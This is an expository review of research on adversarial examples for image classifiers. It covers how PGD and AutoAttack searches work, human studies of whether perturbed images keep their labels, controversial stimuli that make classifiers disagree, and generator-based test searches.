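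Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation of the mismatch with people. They started from images of random noise and changed each one until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class, such as "cat". The results still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space. By the same measure, real photographs of a class vary in only about 10. If the network's "cat" region spans nearly all of these dimensions, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

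Among 18 networks, those with smaller class regions resisted harmful changes better. In the most resistant networks, a few of the altered noise images looked like dogs or horses. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. An image that starts as noise and changes little will still vary in nearly every dimension, so the measure partly reflects the starting point. People also recognise a cat in a noisy photograph, so the human category is much wider than the set of clean photographs used for comparison.

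### Using noise error rates in practice

A classifier's error rate under noise is evidence about nearby errors. If it gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees errors close to most of those copies, and experience with real networks suggests that there is also one close to the clean image. Many images have some errors under noise. In a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000.

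Noise tests can also reveal when a search has failed. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only appeared to work because they had disrupted the gradient-based search, and none improved accuracy under noise. In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) therefore propose error under noise as a practical measure for judging defences. This check can be wrong, though, because the digit classifier did worse under noise despite a real gain against small changes.

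A noise test that finds no errors is much weaker evidence. If none of 10,000 noisy copies is misclassified, the 3/n bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. With σ = 0.1 and a flat boundary, that bound puts the nearest error at least 0.34 away. Establishing a distance of 0.5 would take about ten million copies. Heavier noise requires far fewer, around 130 at σ = 0.25, but then the boundary has to be flat over a larger area and people have to be able to recognise the noisier images. If the boundary isn't flat, the test doesn't establish a minimum distance.

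*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses noise to obtain a guarantee for a new classifier, which gives each image the label that the original classifier gives most often to its noisy copies. If at least a share p of the copies receive that label, no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the new classifier's label. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is again 0.23. The guarantee does not cover the original classifier, which may still make an error within that distance, so finding out whether it does requires a search.

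## Searching small changes to an image, and what people see in the results

Most searches for errors close to an image use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from an image that the classifier gets right and looks for a version that the classifier gets wrong, within a fixed perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, which means that each of the image's 3,072 colour values can rise or fall by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even if every value changes by the full amount, the new image is only 1.74 away from the original by the distance measure in the previous section. Researchers usually assume that changes this small preserve the label.

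### How the search works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the search as a maximisation problem. The quantity to maximise is the classifier's loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 2.3 when p is 10%. For an image x with label y and a budget ε, the search looks for the change δ that solves

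maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

It begins at a random point within the budget and then repeats one update, often between 10 and 100 times:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

The gradient, ∇L, shows for each colour value whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss, and how quickly. PGD uses only the sign, raising the value by a small step α if the sign is positive and lowering it by α if negative. The projection, Π, then moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image, so it may range from 92 to 108, and the search starts it at 103 with steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

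Taking only the sign makes sense because the budget limits each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, it would rise most if every value moved by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. The increase would be ε times the sum of the sizes of all 3,072 gradient entries, so many tiny effects would add up to a large one. Real networks aren't linear, so PGD takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. An older and weaker method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

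Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at quite different images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based search would do much better. They also used PGD to make the altered images for adversarial training.

### Why weak searches gave false assurance

Developers of a defence usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the search finds no error. A poor search makes this figure too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that gave PGD no useful direction to search in, so it missed errors that were still there.

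Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this can happen by accident. A network gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct label's score is 5 higher than that of the only alternative, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes the wrong label's probability so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so PGD stays where it started.

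The table compares figures for four CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein retested. The third column gives robust accuracy under an improved form of PGD that still uses the ordinary loss, and the fourth gives it under AutoAttack, their combination of four searches.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD with ordinary loss | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
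| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 71.4% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The conjecture by Mądry and colleagues held up well for their own network, since three additional searches lowered its robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the level-sets network, PGD with the ordinary loss missed almost every error because nearly all gradient entries were zero. For 48 of 49 networks, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One handwritten-digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero.

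### What AutoAttack standardised

Before AutoAttack, each team chose its own step size, number of steps and loss. Croce and Hein fixed these settings so the same test would run on any network without tuning. Their version of PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

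AutoAttack runs this search once with the ordinary loss and again with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, the second loss is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. The search also aims for nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label in CIFAR-10.

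The other two methods in AutoAttack are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four methods fail. Using different methods matters for defences like k-winners-take-all, where FAB found no errors beyond those on unaltered images, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20%.

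Robust accuracy is still only an upper limit, since a better search could lower it. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, therefore also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each network. For k-winners-take-all this is 7.4%, less than half AutoAttack's result. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported a record robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, but a search adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%.

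In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same leader in the CIFAR-10 robustness ranking as two years earlier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained this network on 300 million artificial images as well as real ones. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The ranking is incomplete. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on it in July 2026, none newer than 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% for a network that is missing from the list.

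### Whether people still see the original object

The leading network, with an accuracy of 73.71%, failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. It misclassified 632 of these even when unaltered, and the search caused the other 1,997 errors. The benchmark counts all 2,629 as mistakes because the network's answers differ from the original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people would agree that they were mistakes.

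Three people classified each of the 2,629 altered images into one of ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They worked through batches of 100 at home or in the office over several days, and also classified the unaltered versions. They averaged about 64% correct on the altered images, roughly a quarter less than on the originals. GPT-4 also classified the altered images and got 44% right.

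Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the 727, or about 280 images, most judges chose the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive". In one, the search had turned a horse into something that judges took for another animal. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

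A deceptive image may still be a valid input, but the change has made its original benchmark label wrong. The network's answer matches what people now see, so the image doesn't belong in the error set. An ambiguous image has no correct label for the network to disagree with.

Removing the 727 images raises the network's score to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. Keeping the deceptive images and counting the network's answers to them as correct gives a score of about 80%. In either case, most of the recorded failures remain. The search found errors that people would recognise, but more than a quarter of the failures it recorded were doubtful.

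The validity rule favours the benchmark. One confident person is enough to make an image valid even if the other two saw something else, and two judges can occasionally agree with the original label by luck. A rule that required most people to see the original object would probably reject more images. But some of these tiny photographs are hard to make out, and the judges got more than a tenth of the unaltered ones wrong, so the search isn't responsible for every invalid image.

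Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score 90.46% on the full set of altered images. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network did, and added the average number of correct human answers on the rest. The figure is therefore an upper estimate for these images, and it doesn't measure how well people would do against a search for changes that fool people. Excluding the invalid images, the same method gives 96.46%.

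The human estimate is close to a limit that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted separately in the same work. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and calculated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial data. Reaching the human estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. They suggest that invalid images explain the limit. The match supports this explanation, but both numbers depend on strong assumptions and could agree partly by chance.

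All three judges belonged to the research team. They knew the ten classes and the purpose of the study, so they may have recognised typical signs of alteration that other people would miss. Three people are also too few to show how opinions vary across a larger population. The count of 727 is evidence that the problem is substantial, but not a precise rate for CIFAR-10 or other image sets.

### A dispute over the budget

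A disagreement about another defence shows how much the search results depend on the projection step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a multi-resolution self-ensemble, which combines predictions from several layers of one network that receives the image at several resolutions. In 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported that an adapted search reduced the defence's robust accuracy to almost zero.

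Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a mistake in the attack code. The search ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the altered image produced by the previous one. In each round, the projection limited changes to 8/255 from that starting image instead of from the original photograph. The total change reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Two members of the attack team, including its senior author, acknowledged the error.

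With the correct budget, Fort measured a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes. This preliminary result was for a stronger version of the defence than the one Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so it doesn't show how the weaker version would have done. The top networks in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking score far higher, above 40%.

Fort noticed that some of the remaining errors looked reasonable. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two altered photographs and a short list of labels. Most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. The answers were not counted, and a short list makes it easier to choose the network's label. Two selected pictures can show that a change within the standard budget sometimes alters what people see, but the larger count by Bartoldson and colleagues is much better evidence of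 how often it does.

### Noticing a change and changing one's label

People may notice an edit to a picture and still recognise the object in it, or they may misidentify the object without suspecting an edit. Studies of "imperceptible" changes often measure only whether people notice the edit, which doesn't establish whether they would still give the object the same label.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six search methods that do not limit how much each pixel can change. Three change the colours of a photograph and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Because the changes can be large, the methods' developers need other evidence that people would overlook them. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted a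 method as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2.

None of the six methods came close. Images altered by AdvPP, the most convincing method, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real images, and AdvPP fooled the study's adversarially trained network only 8% of the time. Natural Color Fool, a recolouring method, fooled the network 92% of the time, but its images averaged −1.69 and people spotted them easily. Several automatic measures of image quality still ranked it as the best of the six, so they are poor substitutes for human judges.

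Participants knew that some images had been altered and saw examples beforehand, which probably made them more alert than someone glancing at a photograph online. Nobody asked them what the pictures showed, which matters more for measuring agreement. A lizard with odd red patches is still a lizard to most people, and a network that misses it has made a real error. Some methods change images much more, and one produced pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. To find out whether the errors on those pictures are real, researchers would also have to ask people what object they see.

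### How easily small changes sway people

Small changes to an image can influence people's choices too, although the effect depends on how researchers measure it. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) designed changes that fooled several networks at once, then flashed the pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two labels. The changes affected which label people chose. Bartoldson and colleagues note that images made with ordinary networks fool people only when the viewers have little time to look.

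Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that images made by searching against a robust network mislead people more easily than those made against less robust networks, and that people may fail to work out the right category even with extra time. This fits the CIFAR-10 results. A network that ignores faint patterns can only be fooled by changing features that matter more to the object's appearance, and people often use those same features. As networks become more robust, a larger share of the errors found by a search may therefore be invalid, and checking them with people becomes more important.

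Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used a more sensitive test. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy that the search had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, so the change carried some information that they could use. But they had to pick one of the two pictures, even though both might plainly show something else, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have called the picture a cat.

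Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to a strange or altered image, and participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. But people can predict a machine's mistake without sharing it, just as someone can guess that a child will call a wolf a dog. For measuring agreement with a classifier, the most relevant question is what the image shows, which is what Bartoldson and colleagues asked.

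### When people see a change and the classifier does not

PGD looks for changes to an image that alter the classifier's label but not the label people give. The reverse can also happen, when a change makes people see a different object but the classifier keeps its old label. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) called this excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier ignores differences that matter.

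Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that defences against PGD can make this problem worse. They made small changes to handwritten digits so that people read a different digit, but networks trained to resist small changes still gave the original label. This happens because adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its label everywhere within the budget. If the budget includes an image that people would label differently, the network learns to get that image wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues found a possible case in CIFAR-10, where a ten-step search of the kind used in training made a horse look partly like a dog.

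The same problem affects mathematical guarantees, such as the one by Cohen and colleagues, that a classifier's label stays constant within a certain distance of an image. If people's label changes within that distance, the classifier must disagree with them on some of the images there. Robust accuracy doesn't detect this because it counts a constant label as a success.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed PGD to look for large changes to an image that don't change the classifier's label. Each step reduces the loss, which keeps the classifier confident in the original label. The projection then moves the image further from the original if it is closer than a chosen minimum distance. On CIFAR-10, a standard network kept its label on every image in the study with almost complete confidence, even at a distance of 16, about nine times the usual limit. An adversarially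 trained network did the same.

In a pilot study of these images, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered photographs, 63% of those at a distance of 5, and 8% of those at a distance of 16. There were only 12 answers at the largest distance, but the decline is too steep to be an accident. In 83% of those answers, people chose "cannot tell", so they had not seen a new object, whereas people shown the digits of Tramèr and colleagues did. The images had become invalid inputs, for which a classifier should ideally report uncertainty.

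Random noise of the same size made the photographs about equally hard for people to recognise. The network was still wrong to be confident, since it gave a definite answer where people could not, and two common warning methods based on its confidence flagged none of the images. But these results don't show that the network overlooks one object turning into another. Finding that kind of error is harder to automate, because a program can check at every step whether the classifier's label has changed, but checking whether people would change their label requires people or an imperfect model of them.

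## Images optimised to make two classifiers disagree

A search that uses two classifiers does not need an assumed label. If one classifier is confident that an image shows a 3 and another is confident that it shows a 7, at least one of them must disagree with people, whatever people see. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte give that name to images optimised to produce such a conflict. The search also needs no perturbation budget, because the image does not have to keep looking like an original. People judge the image once, after the search has finished, and decide which classifier was right, if either was.

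The method extends maximum differentiation competition, which Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008 as a way to compare formulas for measuring picture quality. Researchers can also select existing images on which classifiers disagree, but optimisation can produce kinds of image that no collection contains.

### How the search scores an image

Golan and colleagues start from random noise and change the image step by step to raise a score. For classifiers A and B with target labels a and b, the score is

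c = min{p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)}

Here p_A(a) is the probability that classifier A gives to label a. Each classifier rates every label separately, so it can give a high probability to several digits in one image, or to none. Suppose the target is 7 for A and 3 for B. If A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, and B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is 0.80. Because the score equals the smallest term, an image can't score highly if only one classifier gives its target a high probability. In practice the search maximises a smoothed version of the score, which comes closer to the true minimum in later stages. The researchers required a final score of at least 0.75.

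Starting from noise has two advantages. Any shape that people recognise in the result must come from the classifiers, not from a starting photograph. And if a classifier's gradients give no useful direction, the search never reaches high confidence, so researchers notice the failure instead of mistaking it for robustness.

### Results on digits and small photographs

The first experiment compared nine classifiers trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, and 100 ordinary test digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. The second experiment compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in the same way, with 60 people and two batches of 420 controversial images.

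When the search optimised images to make two ordinary networks disagree, people usually saw nothing meaningful in them, so both networks were wrong. One digit network was also trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs, all labelled as non-digits. It still classified images that looked meaningless to the researchers as digits.

Classifiers that learn what each kind of image looks like matched human judgement better. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) has a separate model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Images optimised to make ABS and an ordinary network disagree almost always looked like the digit that ABS chose. The Joint Energy Model (JEM), a CIFAR-10 network, learns both to label images and to estimate how plausible they are. The table gives the average correlation between each classifier's probabilities and people's ratings.

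| Classifier | Task | Test error | Ordinary images | Controversial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | Digits | 0.24% | 0.921 | 0.439 |
| Adversarially trained network | Digits | 1.07% | 0.887 | 0.565 |
| ABS | Digits | 1.00% | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 4.37% | 0.894 | 0.166 |
| Adversarially trained network | CIFAR-10 | 12.97% | 0.696 | 0.340 |
| JEM | CIFAR-10 | 9.71% | 0.827 | 0.351 |

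Of the nine digit classifiers, the capsule network made the fewest test errors but ranked second to last at matching human judgements of controversial images. ABS matched those judgements best, although it was one of the two worst classifiers on ordinary digits. Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that agreed less with people on controversial images. No classifier in either experiment reached the human noise ceiling for the full set of images.

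The CIFAR-10 figures depend partly on the instructions. In a pilot, some participants reported no object in any image that looked artificial. Golan and colleagues therefore told people that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a five-dollar bonus for spotting difficult ones. This probably led people to report objects they would otherwise have ignored.

### Four robust ImageNet classifiers

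The search often produced unrecognisable images when both classifiers had adversarial training. Such an image exposes an error, but it doesn't show where a classifier's boundary between dogs and lions lies. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Golan looked for disagreements on images that people could classify. They tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their accuracies under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 are between 42% and 62%.

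Instead of changing pixels, the researchers searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a description of the class into a picture. The search adjusts those 128 numbers and two more, which set the mixture of the two target classes. To stay close to what BigGAN had learned to draw, the researchers capped the length of the 128-number vector at 11.5, just above its typical length of 11.3 during BigGAN's training. The search minimises

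L = −ln p_A(a) − ln p_B(b)

If both classifiers give their target label a probability of 90%, L is 0.21. If one gives 99% and the other 10%, L is 2.3.

The optimiser is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which doesn't use gradients. In each generation it draws 22 points from a normal distribution over the 130 numbers, and BigGAN turns each point into an image for both classifiers to score. CMA-ES then moves the centre of the distribution towards the points with the lowest loss and stretches it in the directions that lowered the loss. A run lasts up to 500 generations, or 11,000 images. CMA-ES needs only the classifiers' output probabilities, so misleading gradients can't block the search, and it also works on a classifier that researchers can query but not inspect.

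Reznik and colleagues used eight ImageNet classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. These give 56 ordered pairs of target labels for each of the six pairs of classifiers. They ran the search eight times for every combination and kept the three most controversial images from each, 1,008 in all. The first round of 2,688 runs produced all but 17 of these images, so the search found disagreements for nearly every combination of classifiers and classes.

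Sixty participants each judged 168 images, which gave ten answers per image. They had unlimited time to choose between the two target labels and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

ResNet-101 matched people's choices on 51.3% of trials, ConvNeXt-L on 50.8%, Swin-L on 49.3% and ViT-B on 48.6%, compared with lower bounds on the human noise ceiling of between 85.0% and 86.8%. Ambiguous images don't account for the difference, because agreement was also low where people's judgements were clear. When all ten people gave the same label, the classifiers agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When a participant was certain, the classifiers agreed between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time, against a ceiling of at least 92.6%.

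Making people choose between two labels loses some information, because a person who saw neither a lion nor a race car still had to pick one. A confident answer may mean only that the image looked much more like one than the other.

### Why the four scores average 50%

Each image has two target classifiers that give opposite answers, and people had to choose one of those answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers. Because each classifier is a target for the same number of images (504), the four scores must average 50%, which is chance level, however good or bad the classifiers are.

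A classifier can score 50% on images chosen to cause disagreement and still be right much more often on images in general. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two classifiers each match people's judgement on 90% of images, with independent errors. They disagree on 18% of the images, and each is right on half of those. A search that collects only disagreements would therefore give both a score of about 50%.

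None of the four classifiers stood out. If one had predicted people's answers as well as other people do, it would have scored about 86% and the other three would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating human answers from each classifier's preferences in turn, adding enough variation to match the real participants. The classifier used to generate the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images that targeted it. The experiment could therefore have identified a classifier that shared people's judgements on these images.

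In the real data, between 42.1% and 57.9% of answers matched a given classifier in a pair, and no pair differed significantly from an even split. But four classifiers whose flaws were rare and equally frequent would have produced the same pattern, so these scores don't measure how large the failure regions are.

A second measure gives more weight to trials on which the person was certain and the classifier strongly preferred one label. It runs from −1 to 1, and the design doesn't fix its average. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores did not differ reliably from zero. The convolutional networks' strongest preferences therefore weakly predicted what people saw.

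### Classifiers that the search did not target

The search does not push a classifier's agreement with people towards 50% on images optimised against other classifiers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time on images made with pairs of the other three. Reznik and colleagues also ran 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, which is 14 percentage points above the average for the 17 classifiers (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50%, so that average is a little over halfway between guessing and the agreement of two people.

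This is the study's best evidence that robust classifiers share a mismatch with human judgement. It isn't an error rate for ordinary photographs, because the search chose images on which robust classifiers disagree. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. On the altered photographs from 2021, models agreed with each other much more than with people. Selecting for disagreement probably explains the difference.

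The gap between about 50% and 67% also suggests that many of the errors are specific to one network. Testers who reuse controversial images optimised against older classifiers will therefore miss many of a new classifier's failures. To find those failures, they have to run the search again with the new classifier as a target.

Accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attack and network size did not predict which of the 17 classifiers agreed best with people. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 classifiers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so a weaker link could exist. But the results give no reason to expect that a classifier ranked higher on RobustBench agrees better with people on such images.

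The study covers only eight of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Covering all of them would require 999,000 ordered pairs of labels for every pair of classifiers, so a larger study would have to sample the label pairs.

### What robust networks share with people

Other experiments found that adversarial training does make networks more like people in some ways. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied which differences between inputs a network ignores. A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces almost the same activity at one stage of a network as a natural one. The researchers made each metamer by adjusting noise until the activity matched. All later stages then match too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original. If the network ignored only differences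 that people also ignore, people would give the metamer that label too.

People's recognition of metamers from ordinary image networks fell almost to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. But late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every network. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were (correlation 0.31).

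Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. When people couldn't recognise a metamer, the other networks usually couldn't either, which suggests that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks don't. The higher agreement on untargeted images in the BigGAN experiment fits this explanation.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used projected gradient descent (PGD) to change photographs by a distance of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 don't stop people recognising an object. When an adversarially trained network guided the change, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the search aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, whereas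 guessing would give 11%.

These changes are small compared with the distance between photographs, but a change of 30 is about five times the maximum distance of 6.1 that a budget of 4/255 allows in images of this size. It also took roughly twice as large a change to reduce people's accuracy as much as the networks'.

Both sets of findings can hold because they concern different images and different kinds of agreement. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's labels only near the training photographs, not the boundaries between categories farther away, and the BigGAN search could use any image the generator could produce. The method of Gaziv and colleagues also works if the network responds to just some of the features that people use. Adding enough fur and a snout to a picture of a bird may lead both people and the network to label it a dog. For the network to agree with people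 about a picture that mixes features of a dog and a lion, it must also weigh those features as people do.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured such a boundary directly in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*. They mixed the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions, had an image generator draw 300 pictures, and showed these to people and eight ImageNet classifiers. People and classifiers both moved from "duck" to "rabbit" as the share of rabbit rose, but the classifiers generally switched earlier, and most switched more abruptly. A shifted boundary like this doesn't affect accuracy on clear ducks and rabbits, but it makes people and classifiers disagree on images that fall between their two boundaries. It can explain only part of the BigGAN result, since all ten participants agreed on many of those images.

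### Attempts to close the gap

In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte concludes from the digit work that human vision combines fast recognition with generative computation, in which the brain imagines what could have produced an image. The advantage of ABS on digits supports this. The evidence from photographs is weaker, because JEM was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks on controversial images. Reznik and colleagues also point to the human-like errors of image generators used as classifiers, but the blurring experiments described earlier suggest that low resolution explains part of that similarity. Nobody has yet tested generative classifiers on controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

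Another approach is to train on people's answers. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 images of digits that either made two classifiers disagree or left one undecided, using a diffusion model to keep the digits natural-looking. After excluding 154 of 400 participants, mostly for inattention, they had 116,715 answers. On close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers named one of the two target digits.

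Further training on these answers raised the networks' accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 20 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's uncertainty rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Wei and colleagues measured these gains on held-out images of the same kind, so it remains unclear whether a new search against the retrained networks would find fewer errors.

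The researchers then trained a separate network for each participant and searched for digits that two particular participants would label differently. These images made the paired participants disagree more often than a random baseline did. The correct label near a boundary can therefore depend on who is looking, so a tester needs several people's answers for each image before counting an error.

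### Errors that both classifiers share

A search for disagreement cannot find an input that both classifiers get wrong in the same way. Adding a third classifier helps only if it classifies that input differently. This is a serious limitation for models trained on similar data.

No experiment with controversial images seems to have tested current multimodal models, and Hu and colleagues leave such models to future work. CMA-ES could in principle search for controversial images using any multimodal model that returns a probability for each label. But that search might miss images on which the models agree with each other and not with people. In a small comparison in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three multimodal models judged which of two generated images expressed a value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The models agreed with each other on 74% of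 judgements, and people agreed with each other on 54%, but the best model's κ with the human majority was only 0.30.

Most of the mismatch came from the models' shared tendency to choose an image when most people answered "about the same". The human majority gave that answer for 30 of the 60 pairs, and the model majority for only 5. When the human majority chose an image, the model majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases. A search for pairs on which two of these models disagree would usually miss this tendency, which was found because people had judged the same fixed set of pairs as the models.

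## Test generators and simulators

The BigGAN search adjusted 130 numbers instead of every pixel. Many other searches also change only a short list of parameters, which a program turns into a picture.

The parameters depend on the program. For a renderer, the kind of software that draws 3D models in video games, they are the object's pose, the lighting and the position of the camera. For an image generator such as BigGAN, they are the input numbers, called a latent code. Individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but small changes to them can alter the style, pose or colour of what the picture shows. Some tools for handwritten digits store each digit as pen strokes, and their parameters are the positions of the points that control the curves.

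The results usually look like pictures of something, and the changes can be much larger than the 8/255 per colour value that PGD typically allows. For example, a search can turn a bus upside down. With changes that large, testers have less reason to assume that people would still give the original label.

### One search, step by step

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe a loop that works with any image generator that uses latent codes:

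1. Choose a latent code whose image the classifier labels correctly, for example as a 7.
2. Make 25 copies of the code and add a small random amount to every number in each copy.
3. Turn the codes into images and run the classifier on them. Each image's score is the probability of the expected label minus the highest probability of any other label. If the classifier gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.06 to 9, the score is 0.84.
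4. If any score is below zero, stop and return that image, because the classifier now prefers another label.
5. Otherwise keep the ten codes with the lowest scores and make 15 new ones. For each new code, cut two of the ten at the same random point, join the start of one to the end of the other, and add small random amounts again. If a number falls outside the range seen in the generator's training, move it back to the nearest limit.
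6. Return to step 3, up to 250 times. If the best score has not changed since the last round, double the size of the random amounts. Once it changes, go back to the original size.

The loop needs only the classifier's probabilities. It doesn't check what the image shows, so a score below zero can mean either that the classifier has misclassified a 7 or that the image has become a 9.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

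Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 best, all of things found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They varied six parameters, three for the object's position and three for its rotation. They first checked that the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, correctly classified 83% of the objects in common views, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs.

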